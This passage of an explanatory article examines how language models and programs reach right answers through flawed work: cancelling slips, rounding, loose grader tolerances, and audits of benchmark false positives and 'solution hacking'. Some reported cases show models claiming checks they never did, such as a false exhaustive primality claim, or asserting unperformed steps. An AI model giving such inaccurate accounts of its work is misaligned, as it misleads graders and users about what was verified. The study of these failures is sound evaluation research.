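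Both measures describe an operation, but the chance of absorption also depends on which slips occur. If x is equally likely to be any whole number from −9 to 9, taking |x| loses only 0.95 bits, and a random wrong value matches 1 time in 19, but |x| absorbs every sign slip. Similarly, a problem that asks for the last digit of 7 × 8 always absorbs a slip in the tens column, such as 46 instead of 56, but doesn't absorb 54. The figure of 1 in 10 is right only if errors are as random as the calculation assumes.

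### Coincidental correctness in software

A faulty program can pass a test for the same reasons. Software researchers call it coincidental correctness when a test runs the faulty code and the output is still right. Failed error propagation is the narrower case in which the fault also produces a wrong internal value. In the remainder program, x = 1 shows only coincidental correctness, because 3 × 1 and 1 + 2 both equal 3. This resembles crossing out the 6s in 16/64, where a bad rule happens to give the right value. With x = 3, the program computes 9 instead of 5, and taking the remainder then removes the difference. This is failed error propagation, the counterpart of an absorbed error.

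Two studies measured this on Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six open-source Java projects, with a corrected version for each bug. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) used tests written by the projects' developers. For each bug, students wrote a check for whether the program's internal state was wrong immediately after the faulty code ran, and two of the researchers reviewed every check. The tests failed 930 times. In another 35,466 cases, or 38 for every failure, the internal state was wrong but the test passed. These passes made up 30% of all tests that entered the faulty method (a named block of code).

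Jahangirova and colleagues generated new inputs and compared the faulty and corrected programs as they ran. They first tested individual methods, in 258,372 runs. The fault had an effect visible from outside the method in 139,010 of these. In the rest they found no wrong internal state, so no error disappeared inside the method. When they used artificial faults instead of real ones, an error disappeared inside the method in 3.7% of runs.

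They then ran a whole program, the Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript code to make it smaller. Their inputs reached 22 of its bugs in 528 runs. In 60 runs, or 11.4%, an error arose but left the output unchanged. Only 4 bugs accounted for these 60 runs, and one accounted for 41 of them, so another set of bugs could easily give a different rate.

The published rates have different denominators. Counting only the runs in which the fault made some value wrong makes them easier to compare.

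| Study and setting | Runs with a wrong value | Share that still passed or gave the right output |
|---|---|---|
| Abou Assi and colleagues, developers' tests | 36,396 | 97% |
| Jahangirova and colleagues, single methods | 139,010 | 0% |
| Jahangirova and colleagues, whole compiler | 484 | 12% |

Part of the gap comes from how much code runs between an error and the check. A single Java method is often short, and Jahangirova and colleagues found that in 35% of the methods they studied, the fix changed a return statement or added a condition that returned a result or stopped with an error. In such a method, almost no later operations could remove a wrong value. Many of the developers' tests run through hundreds of methods before they check anything. Abou Assi and colleagues found that coincidental correctness was more common in tests that covered more methods. They also found that the path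 from the error to the output was longer on average in passing tests than in failing ones, and contained more remainder operations and conditions. Since a longer path contains more of most operations, this doesn't show which of them removed the errors.

Distance can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because both include the Closure Compiler. In the developers' tests for it, errors disappeared in about 99% of cases (89 for every failure), compared with 12% when Jahangirova and colleagues ran the whole compiler. One likely reason is that Jahangirova and colleagues compared the complete output, whereas a developer's test may check only part of the result. Abou Assi and colleagues count a test as coincidentally correct even if the error survived in a part that the test didn't check.

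The choice of tests probably matters too. Developers would probably have noticed a bug sooner if it had made one of their existing tests fail, so a collection of bugs that went unnoticed for a while will tend to come with tests that the buggy code passes.

### Where to check

The two studies agree on where errors disappear. In a smaller experiment, Abou Assi and colleagues examined 464 tests on nine faulty versions of two other programs. All 464 passed despite a wrong internal state. In every case the state was still wrong when the faulty function finished, and later code removed the error. Comparing the state at the end of that function with the corrected program's state would have revealed all 464 errors.

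Jahangirova and colleagues similarly recommend checking what a single method returns, because checks on its inner workings would have caught nothing more. For a whole system, they recommend checking intermediate results as well. The check needs to come before the operation that removes the error. In the contest example, a grader has to see the fraction to tell 9/20 from 7/22, because both give the answer 29.

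### Differences from written derivations

If a program has wrongly computed 9, the next operation still uses 9, so only a collision can remove the error. A language model doesn't have to continue from the value it has written, as the line "54 + 4 = 60" showed.

A fault in a program is also permanent. The studies measure how often the same fault goes unnoticed across many inputs, whereas a model may make a slip once and not repeat it. The theory behind squeeziness assumes a single error outside any loop, so the faulty and corrected programs are identical after the error. A derivation can contain several slips, and the correct solution it is compared with may use a different method.

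Programs differ from school mathematics most in their operations. Programs contain many conditions, which often reduce a number to yes or no. Much of school mathematics consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication by nonzero numbers, which always give different results for different inputs when the other number is fixed. If a derivation uses only these operations and uses each value once, a single error will change the answer unless the answer format removes it.

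## How rounding and rough estimates reach the exact answer

Rounding a number or taking its integer part (dropping everything after the decimal point) gives the same result for a range of numbers, so either step can remove errors of many sizes. Wang and colleagues print a derivation in which taking the integer part removed a large error.

### A wrong decimal for the cube root of 2

The problem states that

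∛2 = a + 1/(b + 1/(c + 1/(d + …)))

where a, b, c and d are positive integers, and asks for b. An expression of this form is a continued fraction. Since ∛2 is about 1.26, a is 1. Subtracting 1 and taking the reciprocal gives 1/(∛2 − 1), and b is the integer part of that number.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small specialised mathematics model, correctly rewrote 1/(∛2 − 1) as ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but then calculated the sum as about 3.31758 instead of about 3.84732. Both values have integer part 3, so the model's answer of b = 3 was right and the automatic grader accepted it. Wang and colleagues use this solution as their example of a calculation error in a false positive. The annotators evidently considered the error too large to disregard as minor.

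The derivation contained enough information to rule out 3.31758. It gave ∛2 as 1.25992, and ∛4 is larger than ∛2, so the sum must be more than 1 + 2 × 1.25992 = 3.51984.

| | True value | Model's value |
|---|---|---|
| ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 | 3.84732 | 3.31758 |
| Integer part (b) | 3 | 3 |
| Nearest whole number | 4 | 3 |
| 1 ÷ the part after the decimal point | 1.18 | 3.15 |
| Next term (c) | 1 | 3 |

A question that also asked for c would have exposed the slip. The model started to check the next term and wrote the correct expression for it, 1/(∛4 + ∛2 − 2), but it never calculated the value. Instead, it asserted that the process would repeat similarly.

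The direction of the error also mattered, because the true value is 0.85 above 3 but only 0.15 below 4. The model's value was 0.53 too low. If it had been 0.53 too high, it would have been 4.38, giving b = 4.

### When an estimate proves an exact answer

An estimate can prove an exact answer if it comes with an error bound (a proven limit on its distance from the true value) small enough to exclude every other answer. A rounding boundary is a point where the rounded result changes. The boundaries are the whole numbers when taking integer parts, and 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on when rounding to the nearest whole number.

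If an estimate e has an error bound E, the true value lies between e − E and e + E. If there is no boundary in that range, every number in it rounds to the same result. The estimate therefore proves the answer when

E < the distance from e to the nearest rounding boundary.

The model's value for ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 cannot meet this condition, because it is 0.318 from the nearest boundary, 3, and its actual error is 0.530. Any correct error bound must be at least 0.530, so no further analysis could have turned this estimate into a proof.

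A valid proof needs only very rough numbers. Since 1³ = 1 and 1.3³ = 2.197, ∛2 is between 1 and 1.3. Its square, ∛4, is between 1 and 1.69. The sum ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 is therefore between 3 and 3.99, so b = 3.

Finding c requires slightly more precise estimates. Since 1.25³ is about 1.953 and 1.26³ is about 2.0004, ∛2 is between 1.25 and 1.26, so the sum is between 3.812 and 3.848. The reciprocal of its fractional part is between 1.17 and 1.24, so c = 1.

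A larger error bound is enough if the derivation has already shown that the answer is a whole number. Suppose a count is estimated at 3.4, with an error of at most 0.5. It is then between 2.9 and 3.9, so it must be 3. Without knowing that the answer is a whole number, we couldn't tell whether the true value rounds to 3 or 4.

If the true value lies exactly on a boundary, no estimate can settle the answer, however precise it is. For example, ∛(20 + 14√2) + ∛(20 − 14√2) is exactly 4, because the two cube roots are 2 + √2 and 2 − √2. A calculator might show 4.000000, but any error bound above zero also allows a number just below 4, whose integer part is 3, so the algebra is needed to rule that out.

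Researchers who study flawed derivations use other tests. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, use a separate automatic judge to check for unjustified numerical approximations. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, accept an approximation if the solution states and justifies it and the task permits it. They test whether a solution uses the ability the problem is meant to measure, so they count a numerical search as an invalid shortcut when the problem calls for an analytical derivation. A search with a small enough error bound could still prove the answer, so a solution could fail their test but meet the condition above.

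### Small and large answers

Rough work reaches the right whole number more easily when the number is small. Suppose the answer is N and an estimate is off by a proportion r. The estimate is then off by rN, and it rounds to N if rN is less than 0.5, or

N < 1/(2r).

An estimate that is off by 4% rounds to the correct whole number only if the answer is below 12.5. If the answer is 12, the estimate is 12.48 or 11.52, and both round to 12. If the answer is 240, the estimate is 249.6 or 230.4, which is off by about 10. An estimate has to be within about 0.2% of 240 to round to it.

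If errors are equally likely to be anywhere between −R and R, the chance of rounding to the right answer is 1/(2RN), capped at 1.

| Right answer | Errors up to 1% | Errors up to 4% | Errors up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 60 | 83% | 21% | 8% |
| 240 | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 900 | 6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Of the 1,000 possible AIME answers, only the 13 from 0 to 12 can always be recovered by rounding an estimate with a 4% error. A test whose answers are mostly small counts protects much less against rough work, even though it also requires exact whole numbers.

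### Rounding too early

Rounding an intermediate value introduces an error that later steps can magnify. At 5% a year for 10 years, 100 euros grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.62889, to 163 euros when rounded to the nearest euro. A model that rounds the factor to 1.63 also gets 163. With 1,000 euros, the correct result is 1,629, but the rounded factor gives 1,630.

Rounding to two decimal places can introduce an error of up to 0.005, which grows to as much as 0.5 when multiplied by 100 and 5 when multiplied by 1,000. Rounding at an earlier step can cause a larger error. After 5 years the factor is about 1.276, and a model that rounds this to 1.28 and squares it gets 1.6384, or about 164 euros from the original 100.

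A better approximation can also lead to a worse answer. Suppose a model finds b in the cube root problem directly from 1/(∛2 − 1). Rounding ∛2 to 1.3 gives 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, so b = 3, which is right. Using 1.25 gives 1/0.25 = 4, which is wrong, although 1.25 is about four times closer to ∛2. The larger error in 1.3 is harmless because it lowers the result, moving it away from the boundary at 4.

### Estimates that offset each other

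Several rough values can combine into a good estimate if their errors roughly offset. Suppose a pump removes 97 litres a minute from a tank holding 5,800 litres, and a model must find how long it takes to empty the tank, to the nearest minute. The exact calculation is 5,800 ÷ 97 ≈ 59.8, which rounds to 60. A model that uses 6,000 and 100 instead also gets 60.

Either approximation alone would have given a wrong answer, since 6,000 ÷ 97 rounds to 62 and 5,800 ÷ 100 is 58. But 6,000 is 3.4% too high and 100 is 3.1% too high, so dividing 6,000 by 100 leaves an error of only about 0.3%.

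Unlike the slips in exact sums, these errors don't have to cancel completely. Suppose the true result is exactly 60, and two factors have independent errors that are equally likely to be anywhere from −5% to 5%. The combined error has to be less than 0.5/60, or 0.83%. To first order, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − 0.83/10)² ≈ 16%.

The chance is 17% with one rough factor, so adding a second hardly lowers it. With ten it is still about 7%, because the errors partly offset each other and their combined size typically grows only with the square root of the number of factors.

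### Guessing an exact form from decimals

Some problems require an exact expression, such as a fraction or a square root. A model can calculate a decimal and then guess the expression from it. If it gets 0.2929, it might guess 1 − 1/√2, which is about 0.29289. But 29/99 is about 0.29293, which also rounds to 0.2929, so four decimal places aren't enough to tell which is right.

A match is less convincing when more expressions could have matched. A value given to four decimal places covers a range 0.0001 wide. If 100 candidate expressions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected number of chance matches would be 0.01. With 100,000 candidates, it would be 10. Each extra decimal place reduces the expected number of chance matches by a factor of 10.

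An estimate with an error bound can prove the exact answer if the derivation limits the possible answers. Suppose a model has shown that a probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most 22. Any two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/(22 × 21) ≈ 0.0022. An estimate of 0.318 with an error bound of 0.001 gives a range 0.002 wide, which is too narrow to contain two such fractions. The probability must therefore be 7/22, the one fraction in that range.

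### How much error graders accept

Many science benchmarks accept numerical answers within a relative tolerance, which is a percentage of the reference value. With a tolerance of 5%, a grader accepts anything from 228 to 252 when the reference is 240. An estimate that is off by 4% passes whatever the size of the answer, so large answers no longer protect against rough estimates.

A grader with a 5% tolerance would accept some crude approximations. Using 3 for π makes an answer proportional to π 4.5% too low. For small angles, the sine is close to the angle in radians. An angle of 30° is about 0.5236 radians and its sine is 0.5, so using the angle in place of the sine makes an answer proportional to the sine 4.7% too high.

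If the answer is proportional to π², using 3 for π makes it 8.8% too low, and the grader would reject it. Combining this approximation with sin 30° ≈ π/6, the angle in radians, can either remove the error or increase it. If the answer is proportional to π × sin 30°, the two errors cancel exactly, because 3 × π/6 equals π × ½. If it is proportional to π ÷ sin 30°, the result is also 8.8% too low.

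Benchmarks differ widely in how much error they allow. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses tolerances from 0.5% to 2% for calculations in medical physics. *ABench-Physics* (2025) accepts answers within 1% of the reference. *UGPhysics* (2025), a set of undergraduate physics problems, also uses 1%, but it compares the numbers in scientific notation and ignores the power of ten. Ren and colleagues allow 5%, as do *PhysMent* (2026) and *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The grading code for *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a nuclear science benchmark, allows 15%.

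| Source | Tolerance | Range accepted for 240 | Accepts π ≈ 3 in a proportional answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusrat, beam calibration | 0.5% | 238.8 to 241.2 | no |
| *ABench-Physics* | 1% | 237.6 to 242.4 | no |
| *UGPhysics* | 1%, ignoring powers of ten | 2.376 to 2.424 times any power of ten | no |
| Ren and colleagues, Ran and colleagues, *PhysMent* | 5% | 228 to 252 | yes |
| *NuclearQAv2* | 15% | 204 to 276 | yes |

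A purely relative tolerance fails when the reference answer is zero. *PhysMent* therefore also accepts answers within a small fixed distance of the reference, for problems such as finding the net force on an object at rest. The *NuclearQAv2* code has no such safeguard. It divides by the reference value, so when the reference is 0, the division fails and the code marks even a correct answer of 0 as wrong.

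### Why graders need some tolerance

Two people can solve a physics problem correctly and get slightly different numbers. *UGPhysics* gives several reasons, including physical constants that people round differently, unit conversions, and rounding errors that build up over several steps.

Even a tolerance meant to allow for rounding can be arbitrary about which answers it accepts. Suppose a model uses 10 m/s² for gravitational acceleration when calculating how long an object takes to fall. Its answer will be 1.005% too low if the reference solution uses 9.8 m/s², but 0.955% too low if the reference uses 9.81 m/s². A grader with a 1% tolerance would reject the answer in the first case and accept it in the second.

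One way to choose a tolerance is to measure how much legitimate rounding changes the answer. Nusrat took 300 problems of each type and difficulty and randomly changed their decimal inputs by up to 0.05%. The tolerance had to cover nearly all the resulting changes in the answers, plus the rounding of the final result. For radioactive decay, these two amounts were 0.82% and 0.5%, so Nusrat chose 2%, the next step up on a fixed scale. For beam calibration, they were 0.25% and 0.05%, so the tolerance was 0.5%.

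*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) adjusts the tolerance for each quantity using a sensitivity κ, the largest percentage change in the answer that a 1% change in any one input would cause. The relative tolerance is 1% or 0.1% × κ, whichever is larger. For example, in 100 − 98 = 2, raising 100 by 1% raises the answer by 50%, so κ is 50 and the tolerance is 5%. In most simple products κ is 1, and the tolerance stays at 1%.

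*PhysMent* justifies its 5% less convincingly, by citing small rounding errors that accumulate when a model makes several calls to software tools. Computers normally store decimals to about 16 significant digits, so these errors would rarely come near 5%.

Overly strict grading also causes errors, because it can reject correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 100 questions from PHYBench, a physics benchmark, using a grader that required a perfect match score. After up to five attempts, 56 questions had no accepted answer. The audit attributed 40 of these failures to the grader, 13 to errors in the benchmark and 3 to the model. Removing the 13 faulty questions and correcting the grading raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 26.5% to 90.2%. The grader's main fault was rejecting answers equivalent to the correct one, which a wider numerical tolerance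 would not necessarily fix.

### What a tolerance lets through

Nusrat also measured which mistakes a tolerance would miss. For 97 mistakes a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction factor, Nusrat calculated the wrong answers each would produce in 500 versions of each problem. Counting each difficulty level separately gave 180 cases. In 26 of them, the mistake typically changed the answer by less than the tolerance, and the grader rejected at most 48% of the wrong answers. In the 146 cases where the typical change was at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected at least 71%.

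Some mistakes in beam calibration always passed at the hardest level. One published problem includes a correction of about 1.0022 for the polarity of the measuring chamber and another of 0.9984 for the electrometer, the instrument that reads the chamber. Leaving out the first makes the dose 0.22% too low, and leaving out the second makes it 0.16% too high. Either error alone is within the 0.5% tolerance. Making both mistakes would leave the dose only 0.06% too low, because the errors partly cancel.

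Nusrat reports that GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, gave answers to beam calibration problems that contained two errors that offset each other within the tolerance. The report doesn't show how common such errors are.

A wider tolerance can also hide a mistake that a model makes consistently. Some of Nusrat's problems ask how much radiation a treatment machine should deliver, and the correct calculation adjusts for the patient's distance from the source. Leaving out this adjustment makes the answer 3.0% to 6.5% too high, depending on the beam's energy. Answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched this mistake in 19 of 20 problems. They failed under the 1% tolerance, but the same mistake would pass under a 5% tolerance at the energies where its effect is smallest.

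The *UGPhysics* grader ignores powers of ten, so it accepts 55 milliseconds when the reference is 0.055 seconds. It would also accept 0.55 seconds, which is ten times too long. Strong models make such errors. Nusrat's grader rejected nine calculations by the four best models, and three of these were off by a factor of ten. *UGPhysics* has GPT-4o review only the answers that its rule rejects, so this review can't catch an error that the rule has accepted.

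Ran and colleagues graded six models' answers to 670 atmospheric science problems at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% to see how much the choice affects scores. Widening the tolerance from 5% to 10% raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, and widening it from 5% to 20% raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.4 points, so most wrong answers were far from the reference. If errors below 5% were as common as errors between 5% and 10%, about 0.7 to 1.6 points of the accuracy measured at 5% would come from wrong answers. But small omissions and early rounding may make errors below 5% more common, so grading the same answers at 1% would be a better test.

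Multiple-choice questions can allow much larger errors, because a model can calculate a wrong value and pick the closest choice. If the choices are 2, 5, 12 and 30, any result below 3.5 is closest to 2. Ran and colleagues found that models often did this on problems where their computed answers were far off. After a correction for guessing, scores with four choices were 20 to 39 points higher than scores for computed answers at the 20% tolerance. Removing problems with faulty answer keys reduced the gap to between 12 and 27 points. Picking the closest choice may account for only part of the gap, since a model can also eliminate choices or work backwards from them.

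## How often studies find right answers with flawed derivations

Chance calculations depend on assumptions about how often models make errors and how large those errors are. Finding out how often a flawed derivation actually ends in the right answer requires reading the derivations. Researchers who have done this mostly counted all false positives together, so a reader has to work out from their categories how many could be cancelling errors.

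### Where cancelling slips fall in the counts

Mang and colleagues come closest to counting these cases. They took 170 problems from four benchmarks and collected four solutions to each from Qwen3-4B-Outcome, a small model they had trained by rewarding right final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the 680 solutions and drafted a list of the ways flawed derivations had reached right answers. Four doctoral students then decided whether each solution was a false positive and, if so, which kind. They discarded five problems, mostly because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence. The final list has six categories and 131 labelled issues.

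| Category | Example | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | testing three cases and claiming a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | writing the right value after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
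| Outcome irrelevance | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Cancelling errors fall under outcome irrelevance, along with absorbed errors. Mang and colleagues give their automatic judge "two miscalculated numbers add up to the correct value" as one example of that category. If the students followed the same rule, at most 15 of the 131 issues (11%) were cancelling errors, and the true number is probably lower.

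The line between outcome irrelevance and numerical coincidence isn't sharp, though. One of the judge's examples of numerical coincidence is a wrong list of numbers whose squares have the same sum as those in the correct list. The squares of 1 and 8 add up to 65, for instance, and so do the squares of 4 and 7. A reader could also call this two wrong values whose errors cancel. Counting both categories in full gives a looser ceiling of 37 issues, or 28%.

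A single solution can also contain several issues. One problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy an equation in which f²(n) means f(f(n)). The model stated the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, which is a miracle step. It then checked the pair only for n = 1, which is an overgeneralization. While arguing that no other pair works, it also wrote f²(n) as n² instead of n, which Mang and colleagues label outcome irrelevance.

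That last slip turned the equation into n² + 1 = n + 1, which is false for every n above 1, so a model that followed its own working would have rejected the correct pair. The model noted that the equation doesn't hold for all n but kept its answer anyway. The slip neither cancelled nor got absorbed, so outcome irrelevance also includes slips that a model ignores, which further lowers the likely number of compensating errors.

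Even if all 15 issues were compensating errors in separate solutions, they would make up only about 2% of the 660 solutions that remained after the discards. The share among right answers would be higher, but the paper gives no reliable count of those. One of its tables implies a false-positive rate of 38%, which is too uncertain to use as an overall rate. The table compares human and automatic labels for 403 solutions by the same model, and at face value the human annotators marked 152 as false positives. But 152 flawed solutions should have at least 152 issues, not 131. The table also shows the automatic judge wrongly flagging far more solutions than the accompanying text describes.

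Mang and colleagues also used the automatic judge to label a set of solutions with many more issues. For the same model, it found 67 cases of outcome irrelevance, 175 miracle steps, 213 unverified assumptions and 232 neglected preconditions. Outcome irrelevance made up 10% of these four categories, compared with 17% in the human count. This analysis excluded solutions that Gemini gave a perfect score, which may have removed some whose only fault was a harmless slip. Cases of outcome irrelevance rose to 118 in a model trained to write fuller derivations, which have more steps where errors can occur.

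### How common flawed derivations are

False positives overall are much more common than the slips in these figures. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems with solutions by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review. A derivation counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

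Of the 204 problems, 146 ask for a final answer and the rest ask for a proof. The models gave 117 right answers, but only 58 had sound derivations, so about half were false positives.

| Source of the problems | Right answers | With a sound derivation |
|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset | 52 | 30 (58%) |
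| All | 117 | 58 (50%) |

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have to prove their answers, and a derivation can fail that standard because an argument is missing, even if every calculation is correct. The zero for the Olympiad therefore does not mean that the models miscalculated on all 13 problems.

The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws, but its results table gives the same figure as the share of right answers with sound derivations. The table is more likely to be correct, because its overall rate of 49.6% works out only if 30 of the 52 derivations were sound.

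Guo and colleagues sorted flawed solutions into five types. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% and guessing 34.1%. Calculation errors, mistakes in handling inequalities and circular reasoning made up the remaining 6% or so. These shares cover all flawed solutions, including failed proofs and wrong answers. If the shares were the same among the 59 false positives, only about four would belong to the last three types.

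The count of four solutions with slips may be too low, because Guo and colleagues recorded only the primary error type for each solution. They would probably have listed a derivation with both a logical fallacy and a pair of cancelling slips only under logical fallacies.

### Differences between models and problems

Wang and colleagues also measured the false positive rate, the share of right answers whose derivations are flawed, for older open models. For each of 90 AIME problems, a model generated 256 solutions, and a separate scoring model picked the best one. Meta's general-purpose Llama models had higher false positive rates than the specialised Qwen2.5-Math models. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion.

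The difference came mainly from missing steps and faulty logic. In one case, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to find the ratio of two large sums and then a remainder. It wrote seven headed steps describing what it would calculate, then gave the correct answer, 245, without doing any of the calculations.

The scoring model may have widened the gap. Its developers trained it alongside the Qwen models, so it may have been better at picking out sound Qwen solutions than sound Llama ones. The rates also cover only the solutions it picked, which may be better than a model's typical attempt.

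The false positive rate of the largest Qwen model also rose with problem difficulty across three sets, from school competitions to olympiads. Even with more generated solutions to choose from, some of the chosen solutions with right answers were flawed.

These rates undercount cancelling slips in particular, because Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Annotators counted a pair of slips only if they considered it serious, as with the wrong decimal for ∛4 + ∛2 + 1.

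Errors that don't change the final answer can also fall outside the category for calculation errors. One problem defines 4$ as a tower of powers made of 24 copies of 24 and asks for its last digit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B misread the definition and used only four 24s, but still correctly answered 6. Any positive even power of 24 ends in 6, so both towers do. Wang and colleagues list this as a conceptual error because the model misunderstood the notation.

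### Stronger models on selected problems

Mang and colleagues also tested four models that were among the strongest in September 2025. Each model wrote one solution to each of 32 questions, and human annotators checked the results.

| Model | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

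The totals are below 32, presumably because each model got some answers wrong.

These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They gave Qwen3-4B-Outcome 32 attempts at each question and kept a question only if at least one attempt gave the right answer and every such attempt had a flawed derivation. This favours questions whose answers a model can reach without solving them properly. The experiment can't show how much lower the rates on ordinary problems would be.

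The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. o4-mini's solutions were often so brief that annotators had trouble judging them, which may have raised its rate.

The published examples are mostly gaps in reasoning. In a geometry problem, four points lie on a line, and all the models overlooked some of the orders in which the points could appear. Another problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy

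(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

The answer is 1, because only one pair works, a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial and claimed there were no others. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator when it simplified the equation. Only o4-mini made an error in the working, when it substituted one variable for another. The format makes such an error easy to miss, because a derivation that finds one wrong pair also gives the answer 1.

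Approximations need to be counted separately, and the inequality benchmark by Sheng and colleagues has its own check for them. Ren and colleagues note that top models' accuracy on that benchmark drops substantially when every step must be sound. But that drop combines all the checks, so it does not give a rate for approximations. Even a separate failure rate for approximation or calculation would measure false positives only if it were limited to solutions with right answers.

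### Shortcuts without slips

In August 2026, Ren and colleagues reported the largest and most recent of these studies, on a different fault, "solution hacking". A model that does this reaches the right answer but replaces the reasoning a problem is meant to test with a shortcut. It might search numerically for the answer, try candidates until one fits, or guess a formula and check it on a few cases. The researchers audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and 603 solutions to easy ones.

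The audit found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult set of expert-written questions. These percentages are shares of all audited solutions, including wrong ones, even though the study's definition of solution hacking requires a right answer.

Part of the increase comes from the choice of models. Only strong models were tested on the easy problems, while the figures for harder problems also include weaker ones. Shortcuts still became much more common on harder problems when Ren and colleagues included only the strongest current version from each model family, with rates of 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

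For false positives, the more relevant figure is the share of right answers that rely on a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, 8.2%, and GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weaker reference, had the highest, 44.1%. Among models released in 2026, the share was 11.0% for Kimi K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Ren and colleagues say that this share grows steeply as models get weaker, but that trend depends on the two least accurate models. Among the other nine, the share ranges from 8.2% to 23.9%, with no clear relation to accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered 19.6% of the problems correctly, and 19.0% of those answers relied on shortcuts. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% correctly, and 21.0% of those answers relied on shortcuts.

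#### A correct search that counts as a shortcut

A derivation can count as hacked without containing any error. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested odd numbers near it for primality. It then multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product.

Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because the problem is meant to test number theory, and they object that the model only showed that its candidate matched the product. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so if the six numbers are prime and their product is correct, no other answer is possible and the search proves the result. The solution contains no errors or unjustified steps that happened to lead to the right answer, though it may be weak evidence of the ability the problem was meant to test.

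Most of the shortcuts were guesses. In mathematics, 44% were guessed formulas, 25% were guessed answers and 9% were numerical searches, the category closest to coincidental approximation. The categories don't include slips, so these rates don't measure how often slips cancel.

#### How far to trust the detector

A panel of three language models voted on each solution in this study, and no model judged its own work. To test the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions. The panel found 61% of the shortcuts the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean.

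Some of the missed cases involved false claims that only a calculation could expose. In one, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and an earlier version of the detector accepted the claim. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported. But the rates may not be lower bounds for a group with few shortcuts. If 10 of 100 solutions contained a shortcut, then with the error rates above, the panel would correctly flag about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 90. The reported rate would be 21%, about twice the true rate. Missed shortcuts outnumber false alarms only if the true rate is above about 30%.

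The expert sample probably overstates how often the panel raises false alarms, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an earlier detector had flagged. On easy problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions in total. When Ren and colleagues corrected the earlier detector's rates for this sampling, the estimates for the three strongest models tested at that stage rose in every subject, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. These checks support the claim for the overall rates but don't establish it for right answers alone, so 8.2% could be too high or too low.

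#### Changes between versions and instructions

Newer versions did not always use fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the share of all solutions, right or wrong, that used shortcuts fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

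Ren and colleagues also told models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems, and the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of right answers reached without a shortcut fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Answers that relied on shortcuts account for about 5 of the 8 lost percentage points, and the other 3 were right answers that the panel had considered properly derived.

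Such instructions would probably do less to prevent compensating errors. A model may be able to detect that it is guessing, but it has no reason to decline if it hasn't detected an error.

### Labelling individual slips

To count compensating errors directly, researchers would have to label each step of solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and Graf (2025) used a labelling scheme that could do this in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*. They gave four models three types of problem: multiplying two five-digit numbers, finding two whole numbers from their sum and product, and finding whole-number solutions to equations such as 2x³ = 3y².

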